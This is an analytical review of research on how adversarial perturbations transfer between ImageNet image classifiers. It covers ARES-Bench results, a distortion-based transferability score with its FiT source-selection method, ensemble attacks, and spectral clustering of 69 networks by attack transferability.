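*A Comprehensive Study on Robustness of Image Classification Models* (Liu, Dong and colleagues, 2023) introduces ARES-Bench, a benchmark of 55 ImageNet models, 19 of them adversarially trained. Separate heatmaps cover the 342 ordered pairs among these 19 models and the 1,260 among the other 36. The benchmark therefore leaves out the 1,368 pairs that combine a model from each group.

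The 36 networks without adversarial training comprise 17 convolutional networks and 19 transformers:

| Family | Trained on ImageNet only | Pretrained on ImageNet-21K | Self-supervised | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG | 3 | – | – | 3 |
| ResNet | 4 | – | 1 | 5 |
| DenseNet | 3 | – | – | 3 |
| ConvNeXt | 3 | 3 | – | 6 |
| ViT | 3 | 3 | 2 | 8 |
| XCiT | 3 | – | – | 3 |
| T2T | 3 | – | – | 3 |
| Swin | 2 | 3 | – | 5 |

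The XCiT transformer applies attention across feature channels instead of patches, and the T2T transformer merges neighbouring patches in stages. The self-supervised networks first learned from images without labels. Several entries have the same architecture but different training, such as the three versions of ViT-B.

#### The attack

The main heatmap uses VMI-FGSM, Wang and He's 2021 extension of MI-FGSM. At each step, the attack also computes gradients at several random points around the current image and subtracts the gradient at the image itself from their average. It adds this difference to the gradient in the next step, which makes the change to the image depend less on quirks of the source network at a single point.

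Liu and colleagues used a budget of 8/255, 20 steps and ten random points per step, each differing from the current image by up to 12 brightness levels in every colour value. One adversarial image therefore takes 20 × 11 = 220 gradient passes, compared with 20 for I-FGSM with the same number of steps.

#### Sources and targets

The ConvNeXts were the strongest sources, with much higher fooling rates than the other networks. The ViTs were generally the hardest targets, and transformers overall were harder to fool than convolutional networks. Attacks transferred less well between convolutional networks and transformers than between networks of similar design. The paper describes these differences without giving average rates.

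Liu and colleagues repeated the experiment with four other attacks: MI-FGSM, the input-diversity method, a method that smooths the gradient over neighbouring pixels, and a method that combines gradients from copies of the image at different brightness scales. ConvNeXts were again the best sources and ViTs the hardest targets, and networks again resisted attacks from other architectures better than attacks from their own. The pattern is therefore unlikely to be due to VMI-FGSM alone. However, all five attacks use momentum, so the pattern may not hold for plain FGSM or PGD.

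The collection favours ConvNeXts as sources because each has five relatives among its 35 targets. Suppose that every network fooled its relatives 100% of the time and all others 40% of the time. A ConvNeXt would then average (5 × 100 + 30 × 40) / 35 = 48.6%, and a VGG network, with two relatives, would average 43.4%. ConvNeXts would lead by about five points just because they have more relatives. Their actual lead is probably larger, since the paper calls their rates much higher, but a mean for each target family would show whether they also transfer better to unrelated networks.

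The same bias makes the ViT result more convincing, because each ViT faces attacks from seven other ViTs, more relatives than any other network has, and this should raise its average fooling rate. The seven-network table also supports the result. If we leave out attacks from a target's own group, the three ViTs have the lowest averages (14.2% to 19.2%), followed by BiT-152x4 at 26.4%.

VGG networks were the strongest sources in the 18-network matrix of 2018. ARES-Bench includes three of them, but the ConvNeXts are stronger sources there. The two results are compatible, since ConvNeXt did not exist in 2018. The 2018 attacks also used much larger budgets. Liu and colleagues suggest that ConvNeXt's gradients combine information from convolutions and transformer-like structure. The heatmap is consistent with this explanation but does not test it.

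### Does accuracy explain which targets are hard?

The ViTs make a good test of accuracy because their clean accuracy varies so much with training. Liu and colleagues give these figures for the three families with ImageNet-21K versions:

| Network | Parameters (millions) | Accuracy, ImageNet only (%) | Accuracy, pretrained on ImageNet-21K (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-S | 21 | 74.4 | 81.4 |
| ViT-B | 83 | 75.8 | 84.6 |
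| ViT-L | 290 | 75.2 | 85.8 |
| Swin-S | 47 | 83.2 | 83.3 |
| Swin-B | 84 | 83.4 | 85.1 |
| Swin-L | 187 | – | 86.3 |
| ConvNeXt-S | 48 | 83.2 | 84.6 |
| ConvNeXt-B | 84 | 83.8 | 85.8 |
| ConvNeXt-L | 189 | 84.3 | 86.6 |

Architecture seems to affect a network's resistance to transferred attacks beyond its effect on accuracy. In the heatmap, ViTs are generally harder to fool, even though the ViT-B trained only on ImageNet is 7.6 points less accurate than the corresponding Swin-B. Low accuracy doesn't explain their resistance, because ResNet-50 is almost exactly as accurate as ViT-B (75.9% against 75.8%) and belongs to the group that is easier to fool.

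This argument has a weakness, because the finding describes ViTs in general. Five of the eight ViTs are pretrained or self-supervised and have accuracies between 81.4% and 85.8%. If those five were much harder to fool than the three trained only on ImageNet, accuracy could still play a part.

Errors on unaltered images probably did not produce the ViT result. The paper does not specify whether the heatmap excludes images that the target already mislabels. If it includes them, the ViT-B trained only on ImageNet starts with an error rate of 24.2%, compared with 16.6% for the corresponding Swin-B, which would make the ViT look easier to fool than the Swin.

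Accuracy and design are harder to separate among the other networks. XCiT, T2T and Swin all score between 81.6% and 86.3%, while the VGGs, ResNets and DenseNets score between 69.6% and 78.2%, apart from a widened ResNet-50 at 81.5%. The transformers' greater resistance could therefore come from either their accuracy or their design. ConvNeXts, which are convolutional but as accurate as Swins, could help decide between the two, but the paper does not rank them separately as targets.

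The seven-network table from 2021 gives only weak evidence that more accurate networks are harder to fool. The correlation between clean accuracy and target vulnerability is −0.81, but much of this comes from attacks within the same group, which are especially successful between the two ResNets, the least accurate networks in the table. Leaving out attacks within each group weakens the correlation to −0.37, which could easily arise by chance with only seven networks.

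### Network size and pretraining

Liu and colleagues compare ConvNeXts and ViTs with other families but do not discuss how transfer changes with size or pretraining within a family. They do cover both factors for white-box attacks, though those results don't show how the same networks respond to transferred attacks. Size had little relation to white-box robustness among the networks without adversarial training. ImageNet-21K pretraining made ViTs and ConvNeXts more robust and Swins less robust, and the pretrained ViT-L was the most robust of all.

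The 2021 table allows a direct comparison of model sizes in three families. The means below exclude cells whose source and target models belong to the same family, so the 512-pixel ViT-L does not affect the ViT comparison.

| Smaller and larger network | Mean rate at which outside attacks fool them (%) | Mean rate at which their attacks fool outsiders (%) |
|---|---|---|
| ViT-B and ViT-L | 16.9 and 14.2 | 38.1 and 37.9 |
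| BiT-50 and BiT-152x4 | 44.9 and 26.4 | 14.7 and 11.3 |
| ResNet-50 and ResNet-152 | 31.2 and 27.0 | 29.4 and 31.1 |

The larger network is the harder target in all three families. Size has no consistent effect on source strength, and ViT-B and ViT-L are practically equal as sources despite the difference in depth. Accuracy also rises with size in each family, by 1.7 points from ViT-B to ViT-L and by 5.4 points between the BiT models, so the table can't separate the effects of size and accuracy. BiT-152x4 is also four times as wide as a standard 152-layer ResNet, so the large gap between the BiT models is not due to depth alone.

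None of the three families includes models both with and without ImageNet-21K pretraining. The closest comparison is between BiT-50 and ResNet-50, which have the same number of layers. Attacks made on the three ViTs fool these two models almost equally often, at mean rates of 38.4% and 38.7%, but attacks made on BiT-50 fool the ViTs less than half as often as attacks made on ResNet-50 do (10.0% against 22.4%). BiT also differs from ResNet in design details, so pretraining may not be the cause. ARES-Bench is better suited to testing the effect of pretraining because it includes eight architectures both with and without it.

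### Wider studies that test only some pairs

Searches of work from 2025 and 2026 turned up no all-pairs ImageNet matrix larger than the 69-network one by Hwang and colleagues. Several recent studies cover many networks but use only a few of them as sources.

*On the Trade-Off Between Transparency and Security in Adversarial Machine Learning* (Fenaux, Srinivasa and Kerschbaum, 2025) tests nine attacks on 181 models, 96 of them ImageNet classifiers. Eleven of the 96 served as sources and the other 85 as targets. The tests used 5,000 images and a perturbation budget of 4/255, and the main results are averages over groups of targets. Fenaux and colleagues wanted to use every defended network as a source but judged this computationally infeasible.

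Awad, Mohamed and Gomaa (2025), in *Defense That Attacks*, assembled 72 ImageNet models by taking 36 architectures with and without adversarial training. They called testing all 5,112 source-target pairs computationally prohibitive and tested eight sources on 16 targets, for 128 pairs. The sources were small networks and the targets larger ones, so the results can't show whether attacks transfer equally well from large networks to small ones.

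Stronger attacks require more computation. Awad and colleagues used one that, at every step, averages gradients over 20 versions of the image, from nearly black to full brightness. The VMI-FGSM heatmap in ARES-Bench required 7,920 gradient passes per test image (220 for each of 36 networks), more than twice the 3,450 that Hwang and colleagues needed (50 for each of 69 networks).

Other recent work fills in only one row of a matrix, for a single source model. Wang and colleagues make their adversarial images on ResNet-50 by default and test them on other convolutional networks and four transformers. *NAT* (2025) trains separate networks, called generators, to produce the adversarial changes, with VGG-16 as the only source. Its 41 targets are 16 convolutional networks, seven transformers and 18 hybrids. Because the only source is convolutional, the results can't show whether transformers are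 harder targets in general.

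## A 48-model matrix measured by perturbation size

The matrices described so far count how often a target misclassifies adversarial images. Maho, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Furon (2023) objected in *How to choose your best allies for a transferable attack?* that this count doesn't measure how well an attack is aimed. If an attacker enlarges the change to each image until a robust source network mislabels it, the changes will be large enough to fool almost any weaker target. The fooling rate will be high even if a much smaller change in a better direction would have worked. If the weaker network is the source instead, the changes will be small and will rarely fool the robust one, however well aimed they are.

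The eight-network matrix of Rozsa and colleagues has this problem, since the ResNet images that transferred most widely also had the largest changes. The problem matters less when all sources share one budget, because a robust source then gets no larger change than any other. In *RobustBlack* (2024), attacks made on ordinary networks fooled an ordinary ResNet-50 more often than attacks made on robust networks did, by an average of 35 percentage points. But a shared budget still hides how effective each attack's direction is, because at a limit of 16 brightness levels, an attack that needed only two levels to fool the target and one that needed 15 both count as successes.

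### Scoring the direction of an attack

Maho and colleagues attack an image on the source network and keep only the direction of the resulting change. They then move the original image along that direction until the target network assigns a different label, and record the smallest distortion that achieves this. They measure distortion as the root mean square of the changes to the colour values, in brightness levels.

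Two other types of attack on the same target, white-box and query-based, serve as reference points. A query-based attack has no source network. It sends the target a long series of altered images and observes only the label returned for each. Maho and colleagues ran four white-box attacks and three query-based attacks, the latter with 2,000 queries each. For each image, they kept the smallest distortion from each type.

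The score for a source and target is then

T = (b − d) / (b − w)

where d is the mean distortion of the transfer attack, b that of the query-based attack and w that of the white-box attack. The paper defines the score through curves that plot the share of images fooled against distortion, but the area between two such curves equals the difference between their means. A transfer attack as good as the white-box attack scores 1, and one that only matches the query-based attack scores 0. A worse attack scores below 0, with no lower limit.

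Suppose the white-box attack on some target needs a mean distortion of 0.2 and the query-based attack needs 10. A transfer attack that needs a mean distortion of 4 gets a score of (10 − 4) / (10 − 0.2) = 0.61, and one that needs 12 gets (10 − 12) / (10 − 0.2) = −0.20. The values 0.2 and 10 are realistic. For CoatLite-small, a small transformer, the white-box attack fooled half the images at a distortion of 0.19 and the query-based attack did so at 9.7.

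A source does not score lower just because its target is robust. If all three attacks need ten times as much distortion on a second target (2, 100 and 40), the transfer attack still scores 0.61. But the score does depend on how good the reference attacks are. If a better query-based attack cut b from 10 to 5, the transfer attack that needs 4 would drop from 0.61 to 0.21 for the same source and target. For the same reason, a target that resists query-based attacks will look easier to fool by transfer.

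With the same reference values of 0.2 and 10, a score of 0.5 corresponds to a distortion of 5.1, about 25 times what the white-box attack requires. An attack with a negative score can still succeed in an ordinary transfer test. FGSM with a budget of 16/255 produces a distortion close to 16, so a direction that fools the target at 12 would usually count as a success in a fooling rate, even though it scores −0.20 here.

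The method assumes that the attacker can find the smallest distortion that works, which requires querying the target. Maho and colleagues expect a line search to get close to it within a few queries. Eight halvings would narrow a range of 128 levels to half a level. But a label can switch from right to wrong and back along a line, as *Delving into Transferable Adversarial Examples and Black-box Attacks* found for ResNet-152, so a simple search may miss the first point where the label becomes wrong. An attacker who can submit only one finished image can't search, so a fooling rate at a fixed distortion size better describes that attacker's chances.

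### The networks and the matrix

The collection has 48 ImageNet networks from 15 architectures, with at least three for each architecture except ReXNet, which has two. Of these, 29 are convolutional and 19 are transformers or convolution-transformer hybrids. All come from timm except one adversarially trained ResNet-50. Maho and colleagues used 100 validation images that all 48 networks classified correctly.

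Each of the three transfer attacks has its own matrix. DI is the input-diversity method of Xie and colleagues. TAIG combines altered copies of the image with gradients summed along a path. DWP attacks several versions of the source, each with some of its weights removed. Each attack could change a colour value by at most 8 levels, but limits of 4 and 16 gave similar results because the method discards the size of the change.

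Most cells in the DI matrix are negative, so for most pairs the transfer attack needed more distortion than the query-based attack. DI and TAIG scored higher than DWP, but the three matrices have a similar structure.

Sources differ greatly. PiT-small-distilled transferred well to every target. It is a transformer that merges patches in deeper layers, and it was trained partly by imitating another network's predictions (distillation). DPN-68b, a convolutional network that combines ResNet and DenseNet connections, was always a poor source. The collection also includes PiT-small without distillation, but Maho and colleagues single out only the distilled version.

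The ResNets were fairly easy targets to fool, but the adversarially trained ResNet-50 was very hard. The score adjusts for each target's own white-box and query-based distortions, so this result means that directions found on other networks worked poorly on it compared with those found by querying it, not just that it needed larger changes. Another PiT and ConViT-tiny, a small transformer, were the next hardest targets. This broadly agrees with the ARES-Bench heatmap, in which transformers were harder targets than convolutional networks.

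Networks with similar architectures form visible blocks of high scores, close to 0.7 within the MobileNetV2 and ReXNet groups. There are clear exceptions. EfficientNet-B0 transfers better to MixNet-large than MixNet-medium does, although the two MixNets share a design. ConViT transfers exceptionally well to Twins. Both are transformers, but Maho and colleagues describe the two architectures as very different.

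### Choosing a source

An attacker who doesn't know the target's architecture can't rely on these blocks. Maho and colleagues therefore excluded sources with the same architecture as the target and tested ways to choose among the remaining candidates, of which there were about 45.

One method is to look for a source that resembles the target. The attacker sends 200 ordinary photographs to the target and measures how closely its labels depend on each candidate's, which gives a similarity between 0 and 1. This value is the same whichever of the two models is the source, although transfer is not, so the similarity can't fully predict which source will work.

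The other method requires no queries. For each image, the attacker finds a direction on each candidate source and measures how much distortion along that direction is needed to fool the other networks in the attacker's own collection. Each source's rating is one divided by its mean distortion.

The combined method, called FiT, multiplies a source's rating by its similarity to the target. Suppose directions from source P need a mean distortion of 5 on the known networks and those from source Q need 10, which gives ratings of 0.2 and 0.1. If P has a similarity of 0.5 to the target and Q has 0.8, their FiT values are 0.10 and 0.08. The attacker picks P, even though Q is more similar to the target.

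The table shows the average scores for DI. For the three-source attacks, the attacker takes the three candidates with the highest values and attacks them together.

| Basis for choosing sources | One source | Three sources |
|---|---|---|
| Random | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Fooling rate | −0.21 | 0.53 |
| Similarity to the target | 0.18 | 0.59 |
| Distortion on known networks | 0.38 | 0.62 |
| FiT (similarity and distortion) | 0.40 | 0.64 |
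| Best possible choice | 0.52 | 0.72 |

Choosing a single source by its fooling rate was slightly worse than choosing at random. This supports the objection to fooling rates, at least when distortion is the measure of success. Choosing by distortion on known networks gave most of the improvement, and the 200 queries to the target added only 0.02. With the reference values used earlier, a random source needs a distortion of about 11.6, the FiT choice 6.1, and the best choice 4.9.

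Three random sources together did slightly better than one source chosen with FiT, though they require about three times as many gradient passes. Choosing the three sources carefully raised the score from 0.43 to 0.64.

FiT also improved the other two transfer attacks, from −0.12 to 0.27 for TAIG and from −0.72 to 0.12 for DWP. Plain PGD and I-FGSM still did not match the query-based attack with FiT, scoring −0.01 and −0.03. With the best possible source, both reached 0.29. White-box methods beat DI on some images that needed little distortion, though. When FiT chose the attack as well as the source, the score rose to 0.48, the highest that Maho and colleagues obtained for a single source without knowing the best choice in advance.

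In *What Makes Adversarial Examples Transfer Across Deepfake Detectors?*, Mamede, Neto and Sequeira (2026) found a similar gap between average and well-chosen sources on another task, classifying face images as real or manipulated. They tested all 3,540 ordered pairs of 60 networks, and the mean fooling rate was 7.2% for one attack and 19.5% for the other. The rate rose to 64.5% when they counted an image as a success if either attack on any eligible source fooled the target. They excluded sources that shared the target's architecture or whose training data included all of the target's manipulated training images.

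That rate is an upper bound for an attacker with this collection of sources. The study's rules make 30 or 40 sources eligible for each target, so an attacker who doesn't know which one will work may have to submit 60 to 80 versions of an image. Still, the rate shows how much a column mean can understate a target's vulnerability to an attacker who can try several sources.

### Differences between images

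The best source also varies from image to image. For a typical target, the leading source was best on about 60% of the images, and this share fell as Maho and colleagues added more candidates. An attacker who chose the best source for each image scored about 0.5, while one who used the best single source for all images scored below 0.5. Images that needed a large distortion with one attack method usually needed it with the others too.

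One photograph of a tram shows how much the source model can matter. Fooling DPN-92 took a distortion of 6.9 with the best source, 7.5 with the one FiT chose, and 33.3 with a random one. With the worst source it took 128.7, about half the brightness range, which made the image unrecognisable.

Such extremes strongly affect the score because it depends on mean distortion. In a set of 100 images, replacing one distortion of 7.5 with 128.7 raises the mean by 1.2, which lowers the score by 0.12 when the reference values are 0.2 and 10. Some of the strongly negative cells may therefore be due to a few very hard images. A score based on median distortion would show whether they are.

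*Selection of Source Images Heavily Influences the Effectiveness of Adversarial Attacks* examined variation between images on a larger scale, using 19,025 validation images that seven networks all classified correctly. It counted how many of the 42 ordered network pairs each image transferred across. Averaged over three attacks, 585 images transferred across fewer than five pairs and 1,743 across more than 25. Images transferred more easily when a network gave its second-ranked label almost as much probability as its first. For PGD, the ratio of the two probabilities correlated at 0.58 with the number of successful transfers.

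The same study drew 10,000 random samples of 1,000 images each and found that a pair's fooling rate could differ by up to 12.5 percentage points between samples. Chance alone would produce a gap of about this size. With 1,000 images, a rate near 50% has a standard error of 1.6 points, and the highest and lowest rates across 10,000 such samples typically lie about 12 points apart. Two studies that each draw one sample would rarely differ by that much.

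The sampling error is larger for Maho and colleagues, who used only 100 images and measured distortion, which a few extreme values can shift a lot. Averaging over hundreds of pairs doesn't remove this error, because every pair uses the same 100 images. Large differences, such as −0.16 versus 0.40, are probably reliable, particularly as the three attacks agree, but small ones, such as 0.38 versus 0.40, are not.

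The search for the smallest distortion stops at any wrong label, so many successful transfers may be mild errors. *Evaluating Adversarial Attacks on ImageNet* found that 71% of successful transfers produced a label already among the five most likely for the unaltered image. For pictures of dogs and their relatives, 85% of successful transfers produced the label of another animal in that group. In the tram example, DPN-92 gave the label "electric locomotive" to the images from the best source and the source selected using FiT, but "jigsaw puzzle" to the image from the worst source.

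### Attacking many networks at once

An attacker with access to many models can combine dozens of sources instead of choosing one. Maho and colleagues tried this against XCiT-nano, a small transformer, by adding random sources one at a time and averaging their raw outputs for each class. The gains became negligible after about five sources. Twenty random sources reached a score of 0.47, while three chosen with FiT reached 0.56. The experiment had only one target, so it is weak evidence for a general limit of five sources.

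Later studies found gains from using more source models. *Boosting Adversarial Transferability via Ensemble Non-Attention* (2025) tested its own attack and several earlier ones on nine transformers and eight convolutional networks. Every attack's average fooling rate rose as the number of source models increased from four to six to eight.

Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Use as Many Surrogates as You Want*, tested up to 40 sources. Their Selective Ensemble Attack reduces the cost by computing gradients on only a few sources at each step and choosing a new random set each time. The main experiments used 20 convolutional sources, 1,000 images, a budget of 16 levels and ten steps. The targets were two convolutional networks, two transformers and four defended systems. With the momentum method, the fooling rates in per cent were:

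| Sources attacked at each step | Inception-v4 | ViT-B | Mean of eight targets |
|---|---|---|---|
| The same 4 | 89.7 | 54.7 | 72.6 |
| A random 4 of the 20 | 97.7 | 77.3 | 88.4 |
| All 20 | 99.3 | 85.5 | 93.2 |

Changing the sources at each step gave about three-quarters of the gain from using all 20, with a fifth of the gradient passes. The gain was much larger for ViT-B than for Inception-v4, where attacks from four fixed sources already succeeded nine times out of ten.

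When Yang and colleagues increased the pool from four to 40 sources, still using four per step, the fooling rate rose quickly up to 20 and more slowly after that. They attribute the slowdown to saturation. The sampling method probably contributes as well. If an attack picks m of s sources at random for T steps, the expected number that it uses at least once is

s · (1 − ((s − m)/s)ᵀ)

With four sources per step and ten steps, this gives about 18 different sources from a pool of 20 and about 26 from a pool of 40, so adding 20 models to the pool adds only about eight sources to the attack.

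*Scaling Laws for Black box Adversarial Attacks* (2024) reports that the success rate rises in proportion to the logarithm of the number of sources. Each doubling adds the same number of percentage points, so going from 32 sources to 64 helps only as much as going from four to eight. This result comes mainly from targeted attacks. Untargeted attacks followed the same pattern at a budget of 2/255, but at larger budgets the success rate quickly levelled off near 100%.

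The attack method also affects how much additional sources help. When the networks' gradients conflict, simply averaging them can cancel out useful changes. *Scaling Laws for Black box Adversarial Attacks* found the logarithmic pattern only with methods designed to reduce this conflict. MI-FGSM also improved with more sources but performed worse than those methods.

Transfer also depends on the mix of source architectures. Yang and colleagues compared groups of four sources from a single family with a group of one ResNet, one VGG, one DenseNet and one DPN. Two of the eight targets, VGG-19 and DenseNet-121, were also sources in some groups. On the other six, the mixed group had a mean fooling rate of 71.9%, against 69.9% for four DenseNets, 67.4% for four DPNs, 65.6% for four ResNets and 55.2% for four VGGs. The low VGG result contrasts with the 18-network matrix, where VGGs were the strongest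 single sources, but four of these six targets were defended systems and the other two were transformers.

Adding a transformer to the source models had a much greater effect when the target was also a transformer. Yang and colleagues started with three convolutional sources, which fooled the transformer DeiT-B on 58.8% of images. They then added a fourth source and used a random three of the four at each step, so the number of gradient passes stayed the same. Adding a ResNet-50 raised the rate to 63.7%, and adding a DenseNet-201 raised it to 66.9%. The transformers ViT-B and CaiT-S raised it to 84.4% and 93.8%. Against the convolutional DPN-131, all four additions gave rates between 95.9% and 97.5%.

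## Grouping 69 networks of similar accuracy by how attacks transfer between them

Yang and colleagues grouped their source models by design name, which can mislead for mixed designs such as ConvNeXt. Hwang and colleagues instead measured transfer between all pairs of 69 networks from timm and clustered the networks using only those results.

All 69 networks classify between 79% and 83% of unaltered images correctly. Hwang and colleagues chose this narrow range to keep differences in accuracy from affecting the comparison. They also excluded networks that used extra training data, distillation or unusual input sizes. In their list of design features, 39 of the networks are convolutional, ten are transformers, eight are hybrids of the two and nine are products of automated architecture search. The other three are MLP-Mixers, which cut the image into patches as a ViT does but combine the patches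 with fixed weights instead of attention.

### The similarity score

The attack was 50 steps of PGD with a budget of 8/255 on 5,000 images. Hwang and colleagues call their score Similarity by Attack Transferability (SAT) and define it as

SAT(A, B) = ln max{ s, (100 / 2|X|) · Σ [1(A(x_B) ≠ y) + 1(B(x_A) ≠ y)] }

The sum runs over X, the set of images that both networks classify correctly. For each image, x_A is the adversarial version made using network A, x_B is the version made using network B, and y is the correct label. Each bracketed term is 1 if the attack succeeds and 0 if it fails. The second quantity in the braces is therefore the average of the two fooling rates, as a percentage. The small constant s keeps the logarithm defined when no attack transfers.

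If A's images fool B 20% of the time and B's images fool A 10% of the time, the average is 15% and the score is ln 15 = 2.71. The highest possible score is ln 100 = 4.61, which a network reaches when compared with itself if the attack always succeeds.

Raising e to the power of the score converts it back to a percentage. The average score for all pairs of the 69 networks is 2.73, which corresponds to about 15%. ResNet-50s that differ only in their random starting weights average 4.23, or about 69%.

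These percentages understate the average fooling rates because they are converted back from averages of logarithms. Suppose one pair has a rate of 5% and another has 45%. Their scores are 1.61 and 3.81, which average 2.71. That converts back to 15%, although the true average rate is 25%. The average fooling rate among the 69 networks is therefore above 15%, but the published average score isn't enough to calculate it. The difference is probably smaller for the ResNet-50s, since copies of one design should have similar rates.

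### From scores to clusters

Spectral clustering turns the table of scores into groups in five steps.

1. Treat each network as a point in a graph and give the link between each pair a weight equal to its SAT score. This gives a 69 × 69 matrix A.
2. Add up each row of A to get that network's total similarity to the others, known as its degree. Put the degrees on the diagonal of a matrix D.
3. Compute the graph Laplacian, L = D − A.
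4. Find K eigenvectors of L. An eigenvector is a list of numbers, here one per network, that L only multiplies by a constant, its eigenvalue.
5. Use each network's K numbers as its coordinates and run K-means, which repeatedly assigns every point to the nearest of K centres and then moves each centre to the mean of its points.

Hwang and colleagues set K to 10. K-means can give different answers from different starting centres, so they ran it 100 times and kept the best result.

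The choice of eigenvectors in the fourth step determines whether the method works. For any list f of one number per network, von Luxburg (2007), in *A Tutorial on Spectral Clustering*, derives the identity

fᵀLf = ½ Σ aᵢⱼ(fᵢ − fⱼ)²

where aᵢⱼ is the similarity of networks i and j. If f is an eigenvector of length 1, this quantity equals its eigenvalue. A small eigenvalue therefore means that very similar networks have nearly the same number, which is what K-means needs to group them. The standard method uses the eigenvectors with the smallest eigenvalues, as does *Phase Transitions and a Model Order Selection Criterion for Spectral Graph Clustering* (2016), which also defines the Laplacian as D − A.

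Hwang and colleagues, however, describe using the K largest eigenvectors of D − A. A small example shows what this would do. Take four networks in two pairs, P1 with P2 and Q1 with Q2. Let the similarity be 4 within a pair and 2 between pairs, so that every degree is 8. The eigenvectors of L are:

| Eigenvalue | P1 | P2 | Q1 | Q2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 8 | 1 | 1 | −1 | −1 |
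| 12 | 1 | −1 | 0 | 0 |
| 12 | 0 | 0 | 1 | −1 |

The eigenvectors with the two smallest eigenvalues give P1 and P2 identical coordinates, and likewise Q1 and Q2, so K-means finds the correct pairs. With the two largest, P1 is farther from P2 than from either Q network, so K-means would pair each P with a Q. In larger graphs, an eigenvector with a large eigenvalue can also be close to zero for all points but one, and von Luxburg warns that it then separates that point from the rest.

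The mistake is probably in the description, not the calculation. Hwang and colleagues cite *On Spectral Clustering*, by Ng, Jordan and Weiss, which also uses L but defines it as D^(−1/2)AD^(−1/2). That matrix has the same eigenvectors as the normalized Laplacian, I − D^(−1/2)AD^(−1/2), but each eigenvalue λ becomes 1 − λ, so the order reverses and the eigenvectors with the largest eigenvalues are the correct ones to use. In the four-network example, its eigenvalues are 1, 0, −0.5 and −0.5, and the largest two belong to the first two rows of the table. Hwang and colleagues state in their appendix that they used a normalized Laplacian. The clusters also look right, since a calculation with the wrong eigenvectors would be unlikely to put ten ResNet variants in one group.

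### The ten clusters

The table lists all 69 networks. The last column gives features taken from the appendix's list.

| Cluster | Members | Common features |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | ViT-S, DeiT-S, DeiT-B, ConViT-B, CrossViT-B, ResMLP-S24, gMLP-S | 16 × 16 patches |
| 2 | Swin-T, S3 (Swin-T), Twins-PCPVT-B, Twins-SVT-S, NesT-T, CoaT-Lite-Small, ConvNeXt-T, ResMLP-B24 | 4 × 4 patches in all but ResMLP-B24 |
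| 3 | PiT-S, PiT-B, XCiT-T12, XCiT-M24, TNT-S, Visformer-S, HaloRegNetZ-B | Transformers and hybrids, except HaloRegNetZ-B |
| 4 | HaloNet-50, LambdaResNet-50, BoTNet-26, ECA-BoTNeXt-26, ECA-HaloNeXt, GC-ResNeXt-50 | Convolutional, mostly with some self-attention |
| 5 | LamHaloBoTNet-50, Halo2BoTNet-50, SE-BoTNet-33, SE-HaloNet-33, GC-ResNet-50, ECA-Net-33 | Convolutional, mostly with some self-attention |
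| 6 | ResNet-50 (three versions), ResNet-101, ResNet-V2-50, ResNet-V2-101, ResNeXt-50, Wide ResNet-50, SE-ResNet-50, SE-ResNeXt-50, DPN-107, Xception-65 | 7 × 7 first layer in all but Xception-65 |
| 7 | EfficientNet-B2, MixNet-XL, ReXNet, FBNetV3-G, RegNetY-32, NF-RegNet-B1 | Products of architecture search |
| 8 | NFNet-L0, ECA-NFNet-L0, ResNeSt-50, ResNet-V2-50-D-EVOS, PoolFormer-M48, ConvMixer | Various designs labelled convolutional |
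| 9 | ViT-B/32, R26+ViT-S, ResNet-101-C, RegNetX-320, HRNet-W32, DLA-X-102, eSE-VoVNet-39 | Five convolutional networks, one transformer, one hybrid |
| 10 | CSPResNet-50, CSPResNeXt-50, CSPDarkNet-53, NF-ResNet-50 | Convolutional |

Several networks are grouped with a different family than their name or main operation suggests. ConvNeXt-T is in cluster 2 with Swin-T, which also has a 4 × 4 first layer. ResMLP-S24 has no self-attention but is in cluster 1 with the plain ViTs, which use the same patch size. The larger ResMLP-B24, which uses 8 × 8 patches, is in cluster 2. ViT-B/32, a plain transformer with 32 × 32 patches, is in a cluster of mostly convolutional networks.

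These cases suggest that how a network first divides the image matters about as much as whether it uses attention, but the networks being compared also differ in other ways. ResMLP-B24 has smaller patches than ResMLP-S24, but it is also bigger. ResNet-101 is in cluster 6 and ResNet-101-C is in cluster 9. Their first layers differ (one 7 × 7 filter against a stack of 3 × 3 filters), but ResNet-101-C also comes from a separate model library, GluonCV.

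The clusters only partly match the 48-model matrix of Maho and colleagues. In that matrix, attacks transferred unexpectedly well from EfficientNet-B0 to a MixNet, and here EfficientNet-B2 and MixNet-XL share cluster 7. Attacks in the matrix also transferred exceptionally well from ConViT to Twins, but here ConViT-B and the Twins networks are in different clusters.

Hwang and colleagues give each cluster five keywords, choosing features that are common inside it and rare elsewhere. Some keywords seem to indicate features that all of a cluster's members lack. For example, "2D self-attention" and "DW Conv" (depth-wise convolution, which filters each channel separately) are keywords for cluster 9, but according to the feature list, none of its seven members has either.

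#### Input size

Clusters 4, 5 and 10 contain only networks that take 256 × 256 pixel images. They hold 16 of the 18 networks with that input size, and the other two are in cluster 7. Most of the remaining networks take 224-pixel images. NF-ResNet-50 has the same kind of 7 × 7 first layer as the ResNets in cluster 6, but it is grouped with the three CSP networks, which, like it, take 256-pixel images.

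Resizing could produce this split, since it can weaken attacks between 256-pixel and 224-pixel networks but not attacks within either group. The split could also come from design or training, since many of the 256-pixel networks are custom models by the creator of timm. Rerunning the attacks with all images at one size would help distinguish these explanations, though some networks would receive images of a size they weren't trained on.

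#### How firm the groups are

One heatmap in the paper shows clear blocks along the diagonal, but some blocks were bound to appear because it plots distances between the same coordinates that K-means used to form the clusters. A heatmap of the SAT scores themselves is better evidence, and Hwang and colleagues describe its block pattern as weak.

Taking the logarithm of fooling rates probably contributes to this weakness. Retrained ResNet-50s fool each other about 4.5 times as often as a typical pair of the 69 networks (69% versus 15%), but their score is only about 1.5 times as high, so even dissimilar networks have strong links in the graph. Von Luxburg recommends linking all points only when the similarity measure is close to zero for points that are not neighbours, and warns that spectral clustering can be quite sensitive to how the graph is built. Using fooling rates directly, or keeping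 only each network's strongest links, could move borderline networks such as ViT-B/32 to a different group.

The number of clusters, K, was also a choice. One common way to choose it is to look for a gap in the eigenvalues of the Laplacian. Ten would be a natural choice if the ten smallest eigenvalues were all very small and the eleventh was much larger. The gap tends to be unclear when clusters overlap, and the weak blocks suggest that these do. With K at 8 or 12, some groups would merge or split, so whether two similar networks share a cluster is less informative than their similarity score.

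### Design features that predict similarity

Hwang and colleagues also tested which design features are associated with high similarity. They described each network by 13 features and recorded which ones differed in each of the 2,346 pairs. They then trained a gradient boosting model, which adds up the outputs of many small decision trees, to predict a pair's SAT score from these differences. To measure a feature's importance, they shuffled its values among the pairs ten times and checked how much the predictions changed.

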